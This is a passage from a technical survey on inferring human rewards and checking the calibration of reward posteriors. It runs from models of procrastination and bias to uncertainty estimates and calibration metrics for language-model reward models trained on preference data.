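An observer knows that rest is worth 1 and that β = 1, but assumes that people give later rewards their full weight. If the prize is worth θ, this observer expects the log-odds of resting to be 1 − θ. The actual log-odds are 1, so the observer infers that θ = 0. The observer's forecasts for this task are then perfect, so no score, rank histogram or betting test will detect an error in them.

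If the same person then chooses between getting the prize immediately and getting nothing, the check fails, but only because the task has changed. The observer forecasts that they will take the prize with probability 0.5, but they take it more than 99.99% of the time.

A better model would include a weight w, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to later rewards. The original task shows only that wθ = 0, so either the prize is worthless or the person ignores the future. The immediate offer shows that θ is large, so the person must be ignoring the future.

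### Procrastination and long plans

Hyperbolic discounting, a common psychological model of how people discount the future, multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. It explains why someone might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Hyperbolic discounting also explains procrastination. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing gives her a reward of −1 on the day she does it and 2.5 a day later. With k = 1, writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while writing tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So she waits, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the last day the only alternative is not writing at all, so she writes.

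Suppose Alice puts off writing a paper for six days and finishes it on the last day. An observer who assumes she has foresight but acts with random noise will misread this behaviour. If delay is even slightly undesirable, a person with foresight writes on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, an observer using Bayes' rule therefore becomes very confident that the paper is worth less to Alice than the effort of writing it. When she finishes, the observer attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and the estimated reward returns roughly to its starting point. An observer whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the two observers.

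The mistaken observer's forecasts look good for most of this time, because the observer predicts that Alice will probably wait, and she does. In a longer plan, the one revealing choice can be outweighed by many uninformative ones. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks, and forecasts them with probability 0.99 every day, is perfectly calibrated over the 100 days and has an average log score of −0.056. Another observer understands the goal but has a slightly inaccurate model that gives each day's actual choice a probability of 0.94. That observer's average score is worse, at −0.062.

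Language modelling offers a precedent. For a long time, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure.

Adding a shortcut to the goal would distinguish the two observers, because only the one who understands the goal would expect the person to take the shortcut. If the researcher can't change the task, it helps to separately score the few choices where the rival explanations disagree.

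### Does a smoker value smoking?

Testing a model on a new task doesn't always show whether it has identified what a person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. They warn that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. Suppose the smoker would also carry on if a fully effective treatment became available, perhaps because they deny the health risks or expect to relapse. A model that assumes they value smoking would then predict their behaviour correctly in the new situation too.

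People disagree about whether that theory is wrong. Some argue that the smoker acts from addiction and doesn't value smoking, so a helpful assistant wouldn't offer them cigarettes at random moments. Others reply that the smoker really does prefer to smoke, but doesn't endorse that preference and believes they prefer not to. On this view, an observer who dismisses the preference has confused it with the smoker's belief about it.

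The dispute matters for calibration because coverage is defined relative to a true reward. A posterior that gives smoking a high value is correct if the true reward is whatever best explains the smoker's choices, but overconfident and wrong if it is what the smoker would endorse on reflection. We can't tell from the choices alone which definition to use.

A researcher who adopts the second definition could infer rewards from everyday choices, then test them on held-out choices that the same people make after long thought, taking advice or trying both options. This design assumes that reflection brings choices closer to values. The smoker's case makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

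### Inferring biases along with preferences

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's rewards, beliefs, noise level and discounting together. Their simulated people walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

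In one example, a walker eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, so its forecasts of future choices are vague. A fuller model that includes time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

This walker is fictional, so there is no true preference to check the 0.59 against. Evans and colleagues instead compared it with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% of whom thought the walker preferred the café. This comparison only weakly supports the 0.59. If each person gave one answer, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. A probability of 0.59 also doesn't imply that 59% of people should choose the café, since everyone who shared that probability would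 give the same answer.

Their other experiments show more clearly that people take bias into account. When 120 subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had favoured the café before, they rated temptation, whether giving in to it or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Another 71 subjects without this background wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below those two. It therefore reproduces some everyday reasoning about other people, but that reasoning may not be calibrated either.

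### What a wrong bias model costs

With simulated people, a researcher can directly measure how much a bias harms reward inference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents biases as changes to the Bellman equation. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, changing the rewards produces loss aversion, and lowering the discount rate γ produces short-sightedness. The researchers generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and computed the posterior exactly. They measured error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at the start, an observer who ignores the choices scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

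When the simulated people had one of these biases and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, log loss was far higher than with the correct model. It was sometimes even higher than the prior's log loss. Chan and colleagues did not measure coverage, but this result implies that the posterior was miscalibrated, because a calibrated posterior can't have a higher average log loss than the prior if the true rewards come from that prior.

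In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the person's planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the person considered both rewards, and so wrongly infers that the small one is nearly as good as the large one.

An approximate model of the bias was often much better than none. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

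Correctly modelled biases can even make people's reward functions easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, keeping a uniform prior gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was still 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes drove off the road to overtake when they valued speed enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690. The observer needs an accurate model of the bias to gain this much.

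### Small errors in the behavioural model

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for observers who pick the single reward function that makes the person's choices most probable. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log score lost by forecasting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

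Hong and colleagues prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of a person can in the worst case lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error in that person's inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof relies on a person who is unusually likely to choose actions within tiny ranges around those in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

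They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which says that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence at the true reward

With unlimited data, the observer picks the θ with the best average log score. The true θ scores below this by at most the KL divergence, because no forecast beats the true probabilities. If the score also curves downwards by at least c, any θ that scores nearly as well as the best one must be close to it. This curvature condition only has to hold for the observer's own model, so the observer can check it.

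In the example with one feature and β = 1, c is 0.105 if θ lies between 0 and 2. If someone with θ = 1 chooses A 79% of the time instead of the expected 73%, the KL divergence is 0.009, so the error in θ is at most 0.42. The actual error is 0.32.

The condition fails in some ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be too loose to use. For a short-sighted person, they limit the KL divergence by

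2|A|R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount rate and the assumed one. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, this limit is 500, which rules out almost nothing.

The theorem's bound depends on the divergence at the true reward, but held-out choices measure the divergence at the inferred reward. For the short-sighted person who prefers to rest, the observer infers that the prize is worth 0 and forecasts the person's choices perfectly, so the measured divergence is zero. At the prize's true value of 10, the observer's model predicts that the person will almost never rest, and the divergence is 6.0. A good result on held-out choices therefore doesn't show that the theorem's bound is small. The researcher has to know the true reward to measure the divergence in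 the theorem.

Hong and colleagues included some real behaviour in their experiments. Ten people played a moon-landing game, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and the researchers trained a neural network to imitate them as a group. They then inferred the position of the landing pad from the network's actions, using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the network itself. The error shrank as the model became more like the network. But the most accurate model was correct by construction, because it was the network that had produced the actions, and the method returned only a single estimate, so the experiment did not measure coverage.

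### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

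Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Because of the impossibility theorem about inferring planners and rewards together, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of those tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When they assumed the person was close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

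The tests used 14×14 grid worlds and simulated demonstrators. Some demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type appeared with and without random noise. A method's score is the true reward earned by planning with its inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Observer's model of the demonstrator | Average score |
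|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that starts as optimal and then adjusts | 86% |
| Network that learns with no such start | 3% |
| Exact planning, assuming near-rational behaviour | 72% |

Learning the bias helped when every observer used the same kind of network, but the network planned imperfectly. For optimal demonstrators, the exact planner scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact planner did worse over the full set of demonstrators. All these methods return one reward function with no posterior, so a learned bias model with a calibrated posterior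 remains to be built and tested.

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit β. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that this improved reward inference even for people with systematic biases. The resting example suggests why. If the observer watches the short-sighted person in a task where the prize is known to be worth 10, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0. The observer then treats this person's choices about delayed prizes as random and learns nothing from them, which is better than learning that the prize is worthless.

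### Options the person never considered

Sometimes people choose sensibly from a smaller set of options than the observer imagines. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. An observer who assumes that the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

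Suppose the cheap packet is worth 2 more to a shopper with β = 1, who notices that packet only 20% of the time. The shopper buys the flashy packet with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.82. An observer who assumes the shopper always sees both packets will infer that the flashy one is worth 1.5 more. The observer's forecasts will be accurate as long as the shelf stays the same. If someone points out both packets, the observer will still forecast 82% for the flashy one, but the shopper will now buy it 12% of the time.

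Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20×20 grid worlds with lava, with 24 trials for each type of error. Each simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set of options. The researchers compared the observer's posterior with the one that the correct set would have produced. They call the observer overconfident if its posterior has lower entropy (is more concentrated) than the correct one. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the wrong posterior instead of the correct one.

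| Where the best option is | Observer's assumed set | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller than the person's | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger than the person's | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Overlaps with the person's | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Only in the observer's | Contains all of the person's | Underconfident | 0.23 |
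| Only in the observer's | Overlaps with the person's | No clear effect | 2.06 |

Regret was highest when the person lacked the best option and the observer was unaware of some of the person's other options. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the observer's set, which leads the observer to infer the opposite of the true reward. A few extreme trials, with regret as high as 24.7, account for much of the average regret. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this case less likely.

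A posterior can be spread out and still miss the truth, so its entropy does not measure its calibration. In one trial, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the observer assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. The resulting posterior was less concentrated than the correct one, but it was centred on the wrong rewards and had a regret of 0.67.

### A test that needs no reward

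The Boltzmann model predicts that, whatever the person values, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on β and the difference in value between A and B, not on which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a driver is equally likely to take the motorway or a scenic road, and a second, nearly identical motorway opens. The Boltzmann model gives each road a probability of one third, but a driver who thinks of the motorways as one option would still take the scenic road about half the time.

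Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tested whether judgments of similarity satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They showed people a picture of a food and asked which of three or four others was most like it. In one survey, 207 people answered questions designed in pairs that differed in one option. For one pair, including a strawberry among the options made people more likely to pick a kiwi over a raspberry, while including a pear made them less likely to. The other survey used 100 target foods with randomly chosen options, and about 30 people answered each question.

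The researchers fitted a model with the independence property and applied a classical goodness-of-fit test and a posterior predictive check. The p-values were 0.000015 and 0.041 for the designed questions, and 0.00002 and 0.0056 for the random ones. To measure the size of the violations, they let each option's score shift randomly from one question to the next. In the designed survey, the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 2.1 for the scores. The ratio was about the same in the random survey. A shift of this size would typically change a 50% forecast for a choice between two options to about 60% or 40%.

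Even if each person satisfies the property, their pooled answers can violate it. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this by comparing how surprising each person's answers were. The comparison suggested that people differed (p = 0.03), but not after the researchers removed one unusual participant (p = 0.27). Differences between people would probably be a bigger problem in reward inference, since tastes vary more than judgments of similarity.

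These choices were not about what people wanted, so the size of the effect may not carry over to preferences. The test is still useful for reward inference because a failure counts against the Boltzmann model whatever the reward function is. A pass is weaker evidence, because the short-sighted person in the opening example also satisfies the property exactly.

### Giving people a known reward

The strongest available test on people is to assign them a reward and check whether the posterior covers it. A researcher might pay participants 5 pence for each blue tile they cross and charge them 3 pence for each red one, with different amounts for each participant. The observer sees their choices but not the payments. The researcher then counts how often the posterior's 90% intervals contain the true value of a quantity that choices can reveal, such as the ratio of the two payments.

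If the researcher draws the payments at random from the observer's prior, this becomes simulation-based calibration with real people. The prior is then correct by design, so if the method has already passed with simulated people, a failure must come from how real people turned the payments into choices. The researcher can also hold out some of the choices and compare coverage with choice calibration in the same people, which would show how well choice calibration, the easier test, can substitute for coverage.

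Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If the true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured in 100 independent trials has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 80%. With 11 trials, the standard error is 9 points. Testing several rewards per person gives more trials, but the errors for one person will probably be correlated.

Three studies came close:

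- Ghosal and colleagues had 35 posteriors for assigned rewards, but scored the resulting policies.
- Trinh and colleagues computed bounds on the robot's loss for people whose reward function was known, but do not report how often the true loss was below the bound.
- Hong and colleagues gave ten people a known landing target but inferred only a single estimate from the network that imitated them.

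None of these studies reports coverage of the reward posterior, and no other experiment on people appears to either. The data from the first two studies might be enough to estimate coverage roughly.

Trinh and colleagues found that participants don't always pursue the reward they are supposed to. They may want to finish early, or enjoy exploring the grid. A researcher can reduce the problem by paying enough to matter, testing whether participants understand the payments, and including a few choices in which one option is plainly better.

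Participants who know that a robot is learning from them may also choose differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to convey their objective better. Someone might visit a valuable tile that isn't on the best route to show that it is valuable. A posterior that is calibrated for people who are teaching may therefore be miscalibrated for people who are simply acting, so an experiment should match the intended use.

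### From assigned rewards to people's own values

Poor coverage on assigned rewards would be strong evidence against a method. If it can't recover a simple, explicit reward that people are trying to pursue, there is little reason to trust it to infer their own values. Good coverage is weaker evidence for the method, because assigning the reward removes several of the difficulties of inferring those values.

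Participants know what the tiles are worth, but in ordinary life people are often unsure what they want or want conflicting things. Points on a screen seldom tempt people the way cigarettes or doughnuts do, so an experiment with points may never trigger the biases that matter most. The experimenter also knows the features of an assigned reward in advance, while an observer of someone's ordinary life may leave out something that person cares about.

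Biases may also differ between tasks. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way everywhere, since they probably use different rules of thumb in different domains. Errors that come from the task itself, such as those caused by clumsy controls or by misjudging gravity, seem more likely to carry over if people perform the same task for their own purposes.

Asking people to state their own rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter who collects pairs of behaviour and reported rewards still has to assume which biases affect the reports. If the same bias affects the behaviour and the reports, the posterior could agree with the reported rewards even though both are wrong.

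An experiment with real goods and real delays would be a useful intermediate step. Participants could choose between snacks, or between an unpleasant task now and a longer one next week, while the researcher measures what each option is worth to them by another method, such as binding bids. The bids wouldn't give the true reward either, but unlike points on a screen, the snacks and delays could tempt people in the ways the observer's model has to explain.

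## Calibration measured on preference data for language models

Developers of language models infer rewards on a much larger scale than in the experiments described so far. They show a prompt and two responses to a person, or to another AI model, and record which response the judge prefers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Several recent papers report low calibration errors for reward models, but their labels come from different sources, so the errors don't all measure the same thing.

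### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced the standard model of such comparisons in 1952. If r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, as θ = 1 did in the running example. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so it produces a single reward function.

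Researchers cannot compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network, so they use substitutes. One is an ensemble, in which they train several reward models from different random starting points and use the models' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Another is a Laplace approximation, in which they find the most probable weights, measure how sharply the log posterior curves there, and replace the posterior with the normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature.

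### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, which all use the same frozen language model's representation of the response.
- An ensemble of eight copies of the language model, each adjusted through a small set of extra weights (a technique called LoRA).
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network 20 times and records how much the reward changes.
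- A Laplace approximation for a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

Each method assigns each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and bounds the reward by r ± ku. The researchers set k to 2 for the small networks and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the linear layer. If u were the standard deviation of a correct normal posterior, the bounds would contain the true reward about 95% of the time with k = 2 and about 38% of the time with k = 0.5. The bounds therefore have no common stated probability of containing the true reward that a coverage test could check.

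The linear layer's u is also too small because of how it is calculated. The correct curvature formula gives each comparison a weight of at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and omits these weights to save computation, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Where the data outweigh the prior, this at least halves the standard deviation.

The researchers used Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each method on three data sets: UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They then tested each method on RewardBench, whose pairs of responses cover chat, safety and reasoning.

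### Scoring both orders and centring rewards

Preference data sets usually store the chosen response first. If a researcher scores the forecasts in that order, the first response wins 100% of the time, even when a perfectly calibrated model gives it a 70% chance. *RewardUQ* therefore scores every comparison in both orders.

Suppose a model gives one response in each of 100 pairs a 70% chance, and people choose that response 70 times. If the chosen response is always stored first, the forecasts for the first response are 0.7 in 70 pairs and 0.3 in the other 30. Including a reversed copy of each pair adds 30 forecasts of 0.7 that fail, so the 0.7 bin has 70 successes out of 100. The reversed copies contain no new evidence, so standard errors should still use the original number of pairs.

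The rewards in an ensemble also need centring. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so members can assign very different rewards while predicting the same probability for every comparison. Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them −5 and −6. Both give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two members is 7.1, and the resulting probability bounds run from almost 0 to almost 1. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls both members' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5 and removes the false uncertainty.

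### Calibration of the forecasts and the bounds

The paper focuses on two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. On these models, all four methods had an expected calibration error (the average gap between forecast and observed frequency) below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.01. Across all the models and training sets, the calibration error was typically below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model, where the bound error rose sharply.

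A calibration error just below 0.1 would not be especially good, since the overconfident observer in the 200-choice example had an error of 0.10. The researchers had also chosen each method's settings partly for calibration, requiring errors below 0.05 and 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback data.

The smaller models' forecasts clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. Forecasts near 50% keep the calibration error low almost automatically. When every pair is counted in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has zero error, because each pair contributes one success and one failure.

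The bound error is even easier to keep low. If oₖ is the observed frequency in bin k and uₖ is the average upper bound, then

bound error = Σ (nₖ/N) max(oₖ − uₖ, 0)

Lower bounds give the same result, because a lower bound on one response's chance is an upper bound on the other's. The formula penalises only bounds that the frequency violates, so a method that returned bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the upper bound is 0.8 for two equally large groups of pairs, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Half of the bounds are wrong, but the average frequency is 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the bound error is zero. A low bound error is therefore only weak evidence that the reward posterior is calibrated.

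*RewardUQ* compensates for this with a separate ranking score. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The score goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. Very wide intervals always overlap, so they score zero.

The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The size and prior training of the language model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The gains from size shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to the larger models being more overconfident.

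### From pairs to rankings

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, and good forecasts for pairs don't guarantee good forecasts for that choice. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Annotators then split 50/50 on every pair, so a Bradley–Terry model will learn equal rewards for all three responses, and its forecasts for pairs will be perfectly calibrated.

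The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of those left, and so on. With equal rewards, it predicts that a third of annotators will put B first, but only a sixth do, because B is mostly a compromise. Thies and colleagues illustrate their result about pairs and whole rankings with the same numbers, but with the model's and the annotators' swapped.

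Thies and colleagues also tested existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four responses, one of which is designated the best. They used Plackett–Luce to turn the scores into a probability that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small slip can ruin an answer.

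### Learning from a few well-chosen comparisons

Good uncertainty estimates should help a system choose which comparisons to ask about. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and steering through a maze, rather than on language. Their method lets the weights of a neural reward model vary in only 200 directions and keeps a normal distribution over those directions. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

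The annotator was a program that compared stretches of movement by their true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise that made roughly 5% to 15% of its answers wrong. After eight initial comparisons and 60 further queries, the new method had the lowest calibration error of the five tested and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its own queries. The caption to these results describes three runs on one walking task, but the appendix describes pooling all tasks, so it is unclear how widely the ranking holds.

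Choosing queries for their expected information did not significantly improve the new method's forecasts over random queries (p = 0.077). With queries chosen this way, the method forecast held-out comparisons about as well as a sampling method did (p = 0.064), and took 12 minutes instead of 780.

The true reward was known in this experiment, so Zhou and Biyik could have tested coverage, but they report only the quality of the forecasts and of the policies trained on the learned rewards. The policies performed similarly whichever method supplied the reward, although the forecasts differed clearly.

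Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from crowds of real people. None of the five methods forecast these well, and choosing the queries didn't help. They suggest that the annotators wanted different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't capture. A posterior with several peaks would not solve this on its own, because if the model still assumes one reward function for everyone, the posterior will normally settle on one peak as labels accumulate, however much people disagree.

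### What the labels record

UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback, so a reward model calibrated on it predicts how often an AI judge will prefer a response. The Skywork and Tulu 3 sets combine several sources and record one preference per pair. RewardBench also has one fixed verdict per pair, usually because one response contains an error or is unsafe. A calibrated 70% on RewardBench therefore means the model picks the approved response in 70% of the pairs where it gives that probability, not that 70% of people would prefer that response.

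*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration in another sense. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. To test it, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared them with quality levels that GPT-4o and people had verified. On RewardBench, the calibration error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after further training with quality levels. The paper argues that a distribution with two peaks could represent annotators who disagree, but this test can't check that because each response has only one verified level.

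A reward model trained on human reactions may be tested on something else. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) started from real users' replies to a chatbot. An AI model sorted these replies by how satisfied the user seemed, which produced 186,000 examples. The researchers also corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a refusal that an AI model judged to be justified, so the labels partly reflect a judgment about what users ought to accept. In test pairs where refusing was the approved answer, the smaller of their two reward models chose the refusal 29% of the time without these corrections and 90% of the time with them.

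Peng and colleagues then measured calibration on RM-Bench, another benchmark with one approved response per pair. They used half of it to fit a temperature and an offset that turn score differences into probabilities. On the other half, the calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model. This shows that the score differences can give good forecasts of the approved response. Keeping only the pairs with a difference above 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87%. Peng and colleagues also had 948 held-out reactions from real users, but used these to test whether the model ranks satisfying responses above unsatisfying ones, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

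| Test | What a label records | What a calibrated 70% means |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ*, RewardBench | The approved response of two | The model is right in 70% of such pairs |
| Thies and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | The approved response of four | The response is the approved one in 70% of such cases |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, RewardBench | A verified quality level | The response has that level in 70% of such cases |
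| Peng and colleagues, RM-Bench | The approved response of two | The model is right in 70% of such pairs, after refitting |
| Zhou and Biyik, control tasks | One noisy choice by a simulated annotator | The annotator chooses that option 70% of the time |

The first four rows measure how far to trust a model's picks on a benchmark, which is useful for filtering out doubtful picks, but they provide little information about uncertainty over human rewards. Only the last row concerns choices generated by a reward function, and those choices come from a simulated annotator.

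### When annotators disagree

Even with human labels, a forecast of 70% can have several explanations. Everyone may share the same mild preference and choose A 70% of the time. Or 70% of people may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Or everyone may firmly agree, while the observer is only 70% sure which response they prefer. As in the X-ray example, one label per pair can't separate these cases, but repeated labels can:

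| Reason for the 70% | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference, noisy choices | 58% | 58% |
| Two firm camps | 100% | 58% |
| Firm agreement, observer unsure | 100% | 100% |

*RewardUQ* assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so its models have to treat disagreement between the two camps as noise. Liu, Lu and Sun make the same assumption in the model of heterogeneous feedback they fitted to PRISM. Their work is still more relevant to uncertainty about rewards than the benchmark results are, because its labels are human judgments and its reward intervals had roughly the right coverage in simulations. Everyone in those simulations had the same reward function, so the coverage result doesn't extend to people who want different things.

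Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by contrast attribute all disagreement between annotators to differences in their rewards. Their model is a weighted ensemble in which each reward function always favours one response of a pair. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the functions that favour a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared gap between that weight and that share.

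A small ensemble of reward functions can be close to calibrated. If a researcher used the reward functions of k randomly drawn annotators, the expected squared gap between the ensemble's share and the true share on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of annotators who prefer a given response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would bring the error down to at most 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble with error ε always exists with a size proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known shares, so they build theirs one reward function at a time, training each on the remaining error.

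Their ensembles had a lower error than the best possible single reward function that forecasts a 100% preference for one response in each pair. This is a weak baseline, because on a pair where preferences split 70/30 it has a squared error of 0.09, while a constant forecast of 50% has 0.04. A Bradley–Terry model would be a stronger baseline, because it can forecast 70% from a single reward function.

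Measuring the error also requires several annotators per pair. With n annotators, the observed share varies by chance around the true share p, which adds p(1 − p)/n to the measured squared error on average. For a 70/30 split and five annotators, this is 0.042, so a perfect ensemble would appear to be off by about 20 percentage points. With at least two labels per pair, the researcher can estimate this excess and subtract it.

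Halpern and colleagues discard the annotators' identities, and note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can then produce the same shares. In the ranking example, where every pair split 50/50, an ensemble with half its weight on the order A, B, C and half on the reverse is perfectly pairwise calibrated. No function in it puts B first, although a sixth of the annotators do. The weights describe one possible population that would produce the observed shares, so they aren't the probability that a particular person has a particular reward function. To estimate that probability, a researcher has to record who gave each label and collect several labels from each person.
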